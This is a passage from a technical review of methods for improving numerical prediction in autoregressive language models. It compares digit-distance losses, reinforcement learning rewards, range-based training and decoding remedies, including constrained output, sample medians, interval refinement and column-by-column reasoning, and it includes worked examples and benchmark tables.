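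*Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which cross-entropy seems to favour the worse answer. The correct number is 0.98. The answer 1.01 is off by 0.03 but has three wrong digits, while 1.98 is off by 1 but has one wrong digit. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 in positions where its most likely digit is right and 0.05 where its most likely digit is wrong. Its loss is then about 9.0 if its most likely answer is 1.01, but 3.2 if it is 1.98.

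This example overstates the problem. In standard training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than its own output. A model that gives 0.98 and 1.01 a probability of one half each is uncertain only about the first digit. After "0.", 0.98 is the only candidate left, so the model should predict the 9 and the 8 with confidence. Its total loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, the same as if it had split the probability between 0.98 and 1.98. For such a model, cross-entropy is the same for the near miss and the large error, not lower for the large error.

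Cross-entropy is still a valid training target even though it ignores distance. As Yan and colleagues note, it is a strictly proper score, which means its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. With enough data, a model can learn from cross-entropy alone that some wrong values are more plausible than others. A distance term may still help when data is scarce, because it lets the model also learn something about neighbouring values from each example.

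### Number Token Loss

In 2025, Zausinger and colleagues proposed the Number Token Loss (NTL), which adds a distance penalty to cross-entropy. At each position where the correct token is a number, it takes the model's probabilities for the number tokens alone and rescales them to add up to one. If p_i is the rescaled probability of token i, v_i that token's value and v the correct value, the two versions of the penalty are

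Wasserstein: Σ p_i · |v_i − v|

Squared error: (Σ p_i · v_i − v)²

The Wasserstein version is the average distance between the predicted digit and the correct one. If the correct digit is 3 and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 when the rest of the probability goes to 2, and 3 when it goes to 9. The squared-error version compares the average predicted digit with the correct one, so errors above and below the correct digit can cancel out. If a model gives half its probability to 2 and half to 4, the average is exactly 3 and the squared-error penalty is 0, although the model gives no probability to 3. The Wasserstein penalty for the same prediction is 1.

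*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) used NTL to train models to predict answers to household surveys, and put the extra computation at about 1 per cent.

The distance between two digits can be a poor measure of the distance between two numbers. If the correct answer is 1,000, a model that leans towards 999 puts probability on a first digit of 9, which is eight away from the correct 1. A model that leans towards 2,000 puts it on 2, which is only one away. At the first digit, NTL therefore penalises the answer that is off by 1 eight times as much as the answer that is off by 1,000. It also gives an error in the thousands digit the same weight as an equal error in the units digit.

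### Place weights and the whole value

Fei and colleagues tried to correct both faults with the Numerical Token Integrity Loss (NTIL). In a number with n digits, it multiplies the Wasserstein penalty for digit i, counted from zero at the left, by

w_i = (1 + σ)^(n − i − 1)

With σ = 0.2, the four digits of 4,700 get weights of 1.73, 1.44, 1.2 and 1. The thousands digit gets less than twice the weight of the units digit, although its place value is a thousand times greater.

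NTIL also assembles a complete number X from the most probable digit at each position, using an approximation that training can differentiate. It compares X with the correct number Y in two ways:

L_relative = |X − Y| / max(X, Y)

L_magnitude = ln(max(X, Y) / min(X, Y))

The relative term has a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the correct number is 1, predictions of 10 and 100 have similar relative errors, 0.90 and 0.99, but their magnitude terms are 2.30 and 4.61 because each factor of ten adds the same amount.

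Of the losses discussed so far, only NTIL has a term for magnitude, but it computes that term from X, which is assembled from the model's most probable digit at each position and isn't necessarily a number the model would write. Suppose the correct answer is 4,998 and the model slightly prefers 5,001. Its most probable first digit is 5. During training, the model is then given the correct first digit, 4, and predicts 9, 9 and 8. X is therefore 5,998, which is off by 1,000, whereas the model's own answer would have been off by 3.

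X also has as many digits as the correct number, because NTIL takes one prediction at each of the correct number's digit positions. Even if the model would have generated 470 instead of 4,700, X has four digits. The magnitude term can therefore penalise a wrong leading digit but not a missing or extra digit.

Fei and colleagues mostly tested models that work with images. When one of these models, Yi-VL, read clocks, its accuracy rose from 76.2 to 87.4 per cent and its average error fell from 57 to 27 minutes. Arithmetic gains were smaller, between 0 and 2.6 percentage points for five text models. Removing the magnitude term lowered the score in four of six comparisons and raised it in the other two, so its benefit is uncertain.

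### Two losses from 2026

The Digit Entropy Loss (DEL) of Zheng and colleagues keeps place weights but drops distance. They argue that digits often serve as symbols, as in dates and addresses, and that a model's internal vectors for the ten digits don't follow numerical order closely. Their loss is

L = cross-entropy + α · Σ_t u_t · Σ_i p_i · b_i

Here p_i is again the rescaled probability of digit i, and b_i is −ln s_i for the correct digit and −ln(1 − s_i) for each wrong one. The value s_i is the digit's raw score, mapped to between 0 and 1 independently of the other digits. The same formula applies to every wrong digit, however far it is from the correct one. The place weight u_t is 1 for units, 3 for tens, 5 for hundreds and 7 for thousands, and falls slowly after the decimal point, from 0.98 for tenths to 0.92 for ten-thousandths.

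One study of a distance-based loss trained five models on a large set of mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. DIST², another such loss, trains the model to give some probability to digits near the correct one.

| Model | Cross-entropy | NTL | DIST² | DEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 45.2 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.8 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
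| Mistral-7B | 54.2 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 70.6 |

On four of the seven benchmarks, the models wrote a program that calculated the answer, so part of the gain must come from better programs rather than from writing results more accurately.

Smooth MMD, by contrast, keeps distance and drops place weights. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, start from the error r_i at each number token, which is the model's probability minus the correct one (1 for the correct token and 0 for the others). They define the similarity of two tokens as

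K_ij = exp(−(v_i − v_j)² / 2σ²)

with σ = 2, and the penalty as

Σ K_ij · r_i · r_j + (α/2) · Σ K_ij · (r_i − r_j)²

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens. In the first sum, probability missing from the correct digit partly cancels against surplus probability on similar digits. If the correct digit is 3 and half the probability goes to 2, this sum is 0.06. If it goes to 7 the sum is 0.43, and if it goes to 9 it is 0.49, so the penalty levels off at large distances. The second sum discourages errors that differ sharply between neighbouring digits.

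Zuo and colleagues compared the losses on short arithmetic expressions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Digits per token | Cross-entropy | NTL | NTIL | Smooth MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | up to 3 | 61.9 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | up to 3 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |

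NTL and NTIL made the models with three-digit tokens worse. Zuo and colleagues chose the weight of the NTL penalty by testing it on Qwen models, where number tokens differ by at most 9. Three-digit tokens can differ by as much as 999, so the penalty may have been too strong for them. Smooth MMD avoids this problem because its penalty levels off as the difference grows.

It also adds little training time. A training step for Qwen2.5-1.5B took 3 per cent longer than with cross-entropy alone. NTL made the step 11 per cent longer, and NTIL made it nearly three times as long.

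### Distance may not be what helps

Both studies tested whether the gains depend on distance. Zheng and colleagues added NTL's distance term to their own loss, and average accuracy fell from 55.1 to 54.3 per cent. Zuo and colleagues used only the first sum of their penalty and shuffled the values, so that the loss might treat 3 as close to 8 but far from 4.

| Loss | Word problems | Clock reading |
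|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| With shuffled values | 56.2 | 68.0 |
| With true values | 57.2 | 68.6 |

The shuffled values kept more than half of the gain on word problems and nearly all of it on clock reading. True distances gave the best results on all five of the study's tasks, but often by a small margin. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving digits extra weight in training, which could help even if cross-entropy's failure to account for distance did little harm.

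A loss that penalises numerical distance doesn't always bring answers closer to the correct value. On GSM8K word problems, Zheng and colleagues found that NTL raised the share of correct answers from 54.0 to 55.1 per cent but also raised the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.72 to 0.78. DEL, which has no distance term, lowered the error to 0.63.

### Missing digits and decimal points

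NTL and Smooth MMD add almost no penalty for writing the wrong number of digits. Suppose the correct answer is 4700 and the model has written 470. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to ending the number and 0.1 to another 0. Cross-entropy is high, at −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. But the distance penalties use only the probabilities of number tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, so the 0 gets a probability of 1 and the penalty is zero. If the model instead writes one zero too many, the correct token at that point is the end of the number, where the penalties don't apply. The same is true of a misplaced decimal point.

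DEL is a partial exception. It raises the correct digit's raw score, which also makes that digit more likely relative to ending the number. But it has no term at the position where the number should end.

When tokens can hold up to three digits, a loss based on the distance between token values can also miss length errors. The tokens `0` and `00` both have the value zero, so the distance between them is zero, even though `470` followed by `0` is 4,700 and `470` followed by `00` is 47,000.

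In small decimals and fixed-width numerals, however, these losses can correct an error of scale, because the error also puts a wrong digit in a known place. A model that writes 0.047 instead of 0.0047 has put a 4 where a 0 belongs, so NTL gives that digit a distance of 4.

Zuo and colleagues counted errors of scale among 1,319 answers to GSM8K word problems. With cross-entropy, 16 answers were off by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand, to within 5 per cent. With Smooth MMD, there were 10 such errors, and the number of answers that were ten times too large fell from nine to four. These differences could be due to chance. The 16 errors were less than 3 per cent of the 593 wrong answers, so even a loss that removed them all would hardly have changed the accuracy.

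Zheng and colleagues' results for each digit position also suggest that the gains have little to do with magnitude. DEL raised accuracy by three to five percentage points for the units, tens and hundreds. Accuracy fell from 66.4 to 64.9 per cent for the thousands and didn't change for the ten-thousands. The researchers left out higher places, partly because the models sometimes wrote excessively long strings of digits.

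### Rewarding the finished number

Reinforcement learning can score the number that the model actually writes. In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, a model first trains with cross-entropy. It then writes several complete answers to each question, and software converts each answer ŷ to a value and compares it with the correct value y:

R = −(ψ(ŷ) − ψ(y))²

The function ψ rescales the values so that one dataset's large numbers don't dominate. Before rescaling, if the correct answer is 100, an answer of 101 gets a reward of −1 and an answer of 200 gets −10,000, although each has one wrong digit. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below.

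In tests on 100 datasets in which a model predicts a number from a table of measurements, this raised the average share of variance explained (R²) from 0.612 to 0.646. NTL and DIST² left it between 0.610 and 0.613.

Their other test started from a model that already predicted how long programs take to run on a graphics processor. Further training with token-level losses had a striking effect:

| Further training | Typical error (root mean square) | Rank correlation |
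|---|---|---|
| None | 1.095 | 0.536 |
| Cross-entropy | 16.37 | 0.555 |
| NTL, Wasserstein | 23.99 | 0.539 |
| NTL, squared error | 33.32 | 0.510 |
| DIST² | 560.4 | 0.540 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.094 | 0.598 |

The rank correlations barely changed while the errors grew enormously, so a few predictions must have been far too large. The format had separate exponent digits, and wrong exponents are the most likely cause. Each prediction was the median of 64 samples, so for some programs about half the samples or more must have been far too large. A penalty on the distance between digits made this worse. Reinforcement learning avoided the outliers, but its R² was still about zero, so its squared error was no lower than if it had always predicted the average.

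In principle, this method can correct a wrong length or a misplaced decimal point, because either error changes the finished number's value and so lowers the reward. The tests don't show whether it does, because both formats have a fixed number of tokens, so these errors can't occur.

One reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, divides each reward by the spread of the rewards for the same question. When the model wrote numbers in decimal digits instead of binary ones, training with GRPO made it less accurate than before, and the researchers traced most of the drop to this division. Reinforcement learning also made the models' predictions less varied. When the researchers drew many samples and kept the one closest to the truth, the original model did better, so the training had removed some correct but less likely answers.

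### Training on a range of values

Many measurements specify a range instead of an exact number. A value reported as 1.2 may stand for anything from 1.15 up to 1.25, and if a program is stopped after ten seconds, its full running time is known only to be longer than that. Cross-entropy requires a single correct numeral, so developers usually discard such data or substitute a representative value. Yan and colleagues' boundary marginalization instead trains the model on the total probability of the range.

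It relies on the fixed-width digit tree described earlier, and the model chooses only among the ten digits at each step. To find the probability that the number is at most k, the method follows the digits z_1, z_2, …, z_d of k and adds up the branches that turn off towards smaller numbers:

F(k) = Σ_j P(z_1 … z_{j−1}) · Σ_{a < z_j} p(a | z_1 … z_{j−1}) + p(k)

P is the probability of the digits so far, and p(k) is the probability of k itself. Here is an invented example for k = 237.

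| Digits so far | Probability of a smaller digit | Probability of the next digit of 237 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 (0 or 1) | 0.4 (2) |
| 2 | 0.4 (0 to 2) | 0.2 (3) |
| 23 | 0.4 (0 to 6) | 0.2 (7) |

The branches contribute 0.3, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.032. The number 237 itself has probability 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016, and adding the four terms gives F(237) = 0.508. The calculation covers 238 numbers but needs only three next-digit distributions. The model can compute all three in one pass because the digits of 237 are known in advance.

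A range with two ends needs at most two such paths. For 237 to 684, the probabilities of a first digit of 3, 4 or 5 already include the numbers from 300 to 599, so the model doesn't have to evaluate them individually. The training loss is −ln P(range), which is ordinary cross-entropy for an exact value.

The range also determines which digits the model learns from. For 440 to 449, the probability is p(4) · p(4|4), because the probabilities of the ten possible third digits add up to one. This example therefore trains only the first two digits. A report of "450, to the nearest ten" covers 445 to 454, which includes only half of the 440s and half of the 450s, so the third digit also receives some training.

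The same tree gives quantiles without sampling. To find the median, the search starts with a target of τ = 0.5 and picks the first digit at which the cumulative probability reaches τ. It then rescales the target for the chosen branch:

τ ← (τ − probability of smaller digits) / probability of the chosen digit

In the example, the digits 0 and 1 have a cumulative probability of 0.3, and adding 2 brings it to 0.7, so the first digit is 2. The new target is (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.5. Given a first digit of 2, the second digits 0 to 2 have a cumulative probability of 0.4, and adding 3 brings it to 0.6, so the second digit is 3. The target is again 0.5, and the same step gives 7 as the third digit. The median is 237, which agrees with F(237) being just above one half.

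Yan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known distribution, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows the squared error of the predicted cumulative probabilities, in thousandths, averaged over three training runs.

| Share of exact labels | Whole ranges | Exact labels only | Representative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | – | 34.1 |
| 10 per cent | 7.0 | 15.9 | 29.2 |
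| 50 per cent | 4.9 | 5.2 | 12.3 |

The error was 3.8 when every label was exact. Replacing inexact labels with a representative value did more harm than discarding them, because the model learned to reproduce the substitutes.

The method also helped on real data. In 14,850 measurements of how strongly molecules block a channel in heart cells, about 30 per cent of the training labels were only upper or lower bounds. Using these bounds in training reduced the average loss over all test reports from 5.08 to 4.68, but the model trained only on exact labels did slightly better on the exact measurements alone (6.79 against 6.86). In predicting the running times of graphics programs, where 45 per cent of the training runs were cut short, the method's error was 7 per cent lower than when training used only the completed runs. A second model, Qwen3-4B, showed a similar gain.

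Boundary marginalization uses fixed-width numerals to avoid wrong lengths and misplaced decimal points, but it can't correct these errors in ordinary text. For the running times, the digits encoded a position on a logarithmic scale covering about 4.6 orders of magnitude. The first digit determined the running time to within a factor of about three, so an error in magnitude appeared as a wrong first digit.

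### When the labels are exact

Yan and colleagues also used the tree to compare cross-entropy with a loss based on distance. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = Σ_k Δ_k · (F(k) − h_k)²

where Δ_k is the gap between neighbouring values, and h_k is 1 if the correct value is at most k and 0 otherwise. If a model is certain of 470 and the correct value is 473, the score is 3. Unlike NTL, it takes the whole number into account, so 999 and 1,000 count as neighbours.

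Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on the artificial data with exact labels, three times with each loss. Its average CRPS on test data was 0.2165 after cross-entropy training and slightly worse, 0.2197, after training on CRPS itself. Cross-entropy also recovered the true distribution better, with an error of 0.0034 compared with 0.0058.

This is a single artificial task, and the CRPS training was noisy because each step used only two of the 9,999 thresholds per example, chosen at random. But the task was entirely number prediction, and the score measured distance. If numerical errors came mainly from cross-entropy not accounting for distance, training on distance should have had a clear advantage here.

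## Changing how the number is decoded

Changing the loss requires retraining the model, but other remedies leave its weights and tokenizer unchanged. Software can restrict the tokens the model may write, combine several answers, turn the number into a series of choices, or let the model work the number out before answering.

### Allowing only digits

To constrain a model's output, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others to add up to one. In the first worked example, a model wrote 4700 with probability 0.554. Suppose the software now requires exactly four digits. After 470, the model gave 0.90 to another zero and 0.06 to ending the number. Ending there is now forbidden, so the probability of the zero rises to 0.90/0.94 ≈ 0.957. The number must end after the fourth digit, so the last factor rises from 0.90 to 1. The probability of 4700 becomes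 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.957 ≈ 0.655, and the model can no longer write 470 or 47,000.

Requiring four digits works only because the correct answer has four digits. If the software requires five, the model has to write another digit after 4700, even though it gave a probability of 0.90 to stopping there. Every answer that begins with 4700 is then about ten times too large. Leading zeros avoid this error if the model uses them, since 04700 has five digits, but they only help with numbers that fit within the chosen width.

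A constraint can also force a wrong digit even when it requires the right number of digits. Suppose the answer must have three digits, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to 47 and 0.4 to 382. Greedy decoding picks 4, then 7. The model now gives 0.99 to ending the number, which the software forbids, and 0.006 to a zero. Zero is the most probable digit left, so the answer is 470. Without the constraint, the probability of 470 would have been 0.6 × 0.006 = 0.0036, about a hundredth of the probability of 382. The error occurs because the software applies the rule one token at a time, so it allows the 4 even though the model will probably end the number after two digits.

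A low share of the model's probability on permitted tokens before rescaling is a warning sign. In this example, the share is about 0.01 at the third digit. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks this share when reading multiple-choice answers from a model's next-token probabilities. One faulty prompt template gave a share of 0.000, yet the answers looked plausible.

A fixed-length format fixes a number's magnitude only if it also fixes the position of the decimal point. *RELISH* (2026) tests a baseline that permits the ten digits and the decimal point in a sequence of fixed length. If the point can go anywhere, 4.700, 47.00 and 470.0 are all valid five-character answers. This matters little for ratings from 0 to 5.

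The tokenizer can also cause errors. Yan and colleagues use only the ten single-digit tokens, even if the vocabulary includes multi-digit tokens, and they train their models on numbers written this way. A model that normally writes 4700 as `470` `0` has had little training on `4` `7` `0` `0`, so restricting it to single-digit tokens without further training may make its digits less accurate.

### Combining several samples

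Greedy decoding is meant to find the most probable string. This string is the best choice when only the exact answer counts, but not when a close answer is nearly as good. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to 100, and 0.15 each to 680, 760, 840 and 920. The most probable number, or mode, is 100, although numbers of 680 or more have a total probability of 0.60. The table shows the expected errors if these probabilities are right.

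| Answer | Value | Chance of being exact | Average distance from the truth | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 100 | 40% | 420 | 547 |
| Median | 680 | 15% | 304 | 385 |
| Mean | 520 | 0% | 336 | 350 |

Each answer is best by a different measure. The mean, 520, has the lowest squared error even though the model assigns it no probability.

In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) draw 16 samples from the model and report their mean if the metric is squared error, or their median if it is absolute error. They also give more weight to samples to which the model assigns higher probability. In their main tests, they weight each sample by the cube of its probability.

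They tested three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 on two tasks, using 1,500 examples from each. In the first, the models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, and were scored by root mean square error. In the second, they predicted the number of stars in a product review, and were scored by their average distance from the actual number.

| Task | Model size | Greedy answer | Most probable of 16 samples | Mean or median of 16 samples |
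|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | smallest | 1.078 | 1.448 | 1.028 |
| Similarity | small | 0.685 | 1.019 | 0.649 |
| Similarity | large | 0.628 | 0.989 | 0.610 |
| Stars | smallest | 0.495 | 0.826 | 0.474 |
| Stars | small | 0.301 | 0.444 | 0.285 |
| Stars | large | 0.294 | 0.541 | 0.291 |

The method improved on greedy decoding by 1 to 5 per cent, with the smallest gains for the large model on both tasks. Lukasik and colleagues observe that larger models sometimes spread their probability less, which leaves the method less room to improve the result. For Llama-2 on number series, squared error differed by about 20 per cent.

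When the range of possible values is narrow, software can score a list of candidate values instead of drawing samples. Scoring 11 evenly spaced candidates reduced the similarity error for two of three FLAN-T5 models but raised it for the largest, from 0.713 to 0.741. Sampling reduced the error for all three. For fixed-width numerals, the digit search described earlier finds the median without sampling.

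All of this relies on the model's probabilities being roughly right. *TRACT* (2025) warns that the mean can still have a high error in a model trained with cross-entropy. Taking the mean is also of little use for exact arithmetic, where a majority vote makes more sense. If half the samples for 147 + 255 are 402 and half are 392, the mean is 397, which is wrong.

Magnitude errors affect the mean and the median very differently. Suppose 15 of 16 samples are 4,700 and one has an extra zero. The mean is

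(15 × 4,700 + 47,000) / 16 ≈ 7,344

which is 56 per cent too high, while the median is still 4,700. If the odd sample is 470 instead, the mean is only about 6 per cent too low. Extra digits therefore do much more damage to a mean than missing ones.

Even rare errors of this kind can spoil an average. If 3 per cent of a model's samples have an extra digit, about 39 per cent of all sets of 16 contain at least one such error. The chance that half of the 16 have one is less than one in ten million, so these errors are very unlikely to distort the median. Song and Bahri list two further protections: lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and excluding improbable tokens.

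Taking the median of several samples corrects only occasional slips. If a model gives most of its probability to a number ten times too large, more samples make the median more likely to be wrong. The two cases also have different implications for the late-magnitude explanation. A model that writes the right length in 97 per cent of samples already favours that length, so its occasional extra zero is an error in writing the number out.

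### Narrowing an interval

Another way to obtain a number is to ask which part of a range contains it, then divide that part and ask again. Zhang and colleagues describe NumericJev, a 2026 system by Ye, Liu and Jiang, as using "multi-round interval refinement". The name refers to Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text.

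If each question splits the remaining range into ten equal intervals, a model decoding 4,700 from the range 0–9,999 would choose 4,000–4,999, then 4,700–4,799, then 4,700–4,709 and finally 4,700. These are the same four decisions as writing the digits 4, 7, 0 and 0 in a fixed-width format. But the intervals don't have to follow the digits, so the first question could use 1–9, 10–99, 100–999 and so on. The model would then settle the order of magnitude first, as recommended in the fourth premise.

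Offering more options per question reduces the number of rounds needed. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) gives Jev's limit as 255 options per question, enough to single out one of 65,025 values in two rounds. The audit also reports that Jev gives probabilities to two decimal places and that none was below 0.01 in 2.4 million answers. If this also holds for long lists, the probabilities of 255 options would add up to at least 2.55. Software would then have to rescale them, and couldn't tell unlikely intervals from impossible ones.

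Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested how well Jev picks numbers. They asked it for 100 quotients, and for 100 sides of squares or radii of circles with given areas, each rounded to a whole number from 0 to 100. The quotients all fell close to a rounding boundary. Jev got 44 per cent of the quotients exactly right, and 97 per cent of its answers were within one of the correct number. For the sides and radii, the figures were 39 and 73 per cent.

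Jev returned each number as a single choice, so it didn't have to write a leading digit first or decide when to stop. It usually got the approximate size right but missed the exact value. TypeSafe AI hasn't published how Jev works internally, but for these problems the difficulty was the calculation, not the order in which the digits were written.

Jev's probabilities were less reliable than its choices. In problems with four options and a known distribution, it always picked the most likely option when it had no further clue. But it gave that option an average probability of 89 per cent, when the true figure was 36 per cent. This error doesn't affect a method that only follows the top choice, but a method that multiplies probabilities over several rounds would produce far too narrow a range.

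The form of the question also affects the answer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that models of this kind answer a "score" question with the average level, not the most probable one. If the levels were orders of magnitude and the model gave half its probability to 2 and half to 4, it would answer 3, even though it had given 3 no probability. A "choice" question avoids this problem.

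Ordinary language models can also make such choices, but the order of the options affects them. Zhang and colleagues found that reversing a list of 20 options changed the answer in about 33 per cent of cases, averaged over 11 models. When they averaged the log probabilities over all 20 rotations of the list, so that each option appeared once in each position, reversal changed the answer in 14 per cent of cases on one task and 18 per cent on the other. Their options were topics and customer requests, and the problem might be smaller or larger for intervals, which have a natural order.

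### Working the number out first

When a model reasons in writing, it can add from the right, as people do on paper. By the time it answers, it has already worked out the carries and the length of the sum, so it only has to copy the digits it has written.

Duan and colleagues gave the same quotients and area problems to language models with and without reasoning. The table shows percentages out of 100 problems of each kind.

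| Model | Reasoning | Quotient exact | Quotient within one | Area exact | Area within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | no | 34 | 68 | 24 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | yes | 72 | 73 | 82 | 84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no | 53 | 99 | 45 | 95 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | yes | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no | 60 | 100 | 69 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | yes | 100 | 100 | 96 | 97 |

Without reasoning, the two larger models' answers were nearly always within one of the correct answer, so reasoning had almost no magnitude errors to remove and instead corrected the last digit. By contrast, Qwen3.5-4B got 28 of its 100 quotients wrong with reasoning, and only one of those was a near miss. Missing answers count as wrong, so many of the 28 may be replies that contained no final answer.

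The model also has to write each intermediate result, which it can get wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79. The model correctly writes the partial products 558 and 4,340, then gives their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. This addition has no carries, so a missed carry can't explain the error, which changes the answer by less than 1 per cent.

The steps in a written calculation can also be too large for a model. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network with about 10.6 million parameters that was trained to multiply by writing out the steps. It got the single-digit products and the zeros right, and it added two numbers almost perfectly. But the format required it to add as many as nine partial products in one step, and it solved none of the multi-digit multiplications.

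An obvious precaution is to check each step and repeat it if it fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out how far this can go. Suppose a check rejects each attempt with probability ρ, the system allows R attempts per step, and a share α of the results that pass is wrong. Then all N steps succeed with probability

[(1 − ρ^R) · (1 − α)]^N

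For 100 steps, ρ = 0.5, R = 12 and α = 0.0002, this is about 0.956. If 1 per cent of accepted results are wrong, it falls to 0.36. Further attempts hardly help, because they don't make an accepted result more likely to be correct.

Checking an answer against a rounded estimate takes little computation, but it can miss a single wrong digit. The correct product of 127 × 82 is 10,414, and rounding gives 130 × 80 = 10,400. A check against this estimate would catch 1,041 or 104,140, which have the wrong magnitude, but it would accept GPT-5.2's incorrect answer of 10,314.

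### 220 long sums and products

The Sketchpad comparison shows how well models now handle long numbers when they reason in writing. Mohsenvand fixed the problems and the scoring in advance. There were 20 problems for each length, with sums at five lengths from 10 to 1,000 digits and products at six lengths from 2 to 20 digits per factor. Each model in the table reasoned before answering and had up to 32,768 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. The table shows how many answers were exact.

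| Model | Sums, 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums, 300 digits (of 20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products, 2 to 10 digits (of 80) | Products, 15 and 20 digits (of 40) | Total (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 80 | 40 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 80 | 40 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 80 | 40 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 199 |
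| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 0 | 80 | 27 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 79 | 14 | 156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 80 | 18 | 152 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 19 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 69 | 13 | 121 |

The three leading models got every product right. Each model had one attempt per problem, so a difference of a few problems between two models means little.

Progress on multiplication has been fast. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, April 2026) scored each problem's difficulty as the total number of digits in both factors times the number of nonzero digits. Accuracy often approached zero for scores above 100, the score for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Two 20-digit factors score about 1,440. The study used older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

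Models that failed on long sums either gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed, they finished well within the token limit but gave sums with between 1 and 637 wrong digits. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens in 9 of its 13 failures, and most of the open models also usually failed this way. Gemma 4 31B was an exception, giving a wrong answer in 46 of its 64 failures.

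Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 problems without reasoning and only 3 with it. In all 217 failures with reasoning, it ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

### One column at a time

Sketchpad solved all 220 problems using the same Qwen3.5-0.8B. Unlike the other remedies here, it changes the model, through a trained add-on equal to 1.2 per cent of the model's parameters. The main difference is what the model reads at each step.

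A program lays the problem out on a grid and shows the model a picture of three cells at a time. For addition, the cells contain one column's two digits and the carry. The model outputs the result for that column, and the program writes it down and moves to the next column. For 147 + 255, the model first receives 7, 5 and no carry, and outputs 12. After the hundreds column, it receives a blank column and outputs a stop signal.

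The model can be given only 2,446 different pictures of this kind. Addition accounts for 242 of them, because the carry is blank or 1 and each of the two digits is blank or 0 to 9 (2 × 11 × 11). Multiplication, division and the other operations make up the rest. Mohsenvand checked all of them, and the model got every one right. Without the add-on, it had got 12 right.

Mohsenvand gives a computer-checked proof that the model makes no mistakes on any problem, whatever its length, if and only if it correctly handles every picture that can occur, so checking these pictures is enough to guarantee that the model's steps are correct. The proof assumes that the surrounding program also carries out the method properly.

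No such guarantee is possible from testing alone if each step also reads the earlier steps, as in ordinary written reasoning. For any finite set of tests, Mohsenvand constructs a model that passes them all and fails on a longer problem. The construction adds a small disturbance to the score of a wrong output:

4Rk / (e^c + n)

Here R is the correct output's lead over the wrong one, n is the number of tokens so far, and k is the number of those tokens that record an input to a step. The constant e^c equals 3M + 5, where M is the length of the longest test, so it is 305 if the longest test has 100 tokens. When half the tokens are inputs, the disturbance at 100 tokens is 4R × 50/405 ≈ 0.49R, which is too small to change the output. At 1,000 tokens it is 4R × 500/1,305 ≈ 1.53R, which exceeds the lead, so the model produces the wrong output.

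This proves that passing tests can't rule out a later failure. It doesn't imply that GPT-6.1 Sol or any other real model contains such a disturbance.

Sketchpad is also relevant to the fourth premise. It writes the units digit first and establishes the sum's length, and therefore its magnitude, only when it reaches a blank column. It still made no errors, because each step depends on very little and the grid determines when to stop.

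### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Extra work | Access to token probabilities | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only, fixed width | almost none | needed | wrong range, forced digits |
| Median of 16 samples | 15 more answers | not needed | errors the model makes consistently |
| Interval choices | one question per round | needed for averaging over option orders | a wrong early choice |
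| Written reasoning | often thousands of tokens | not needed | a wrong step, no answer within the limit |
| Code | a short program and its result | not needed | a wrong program, a miscopied result |

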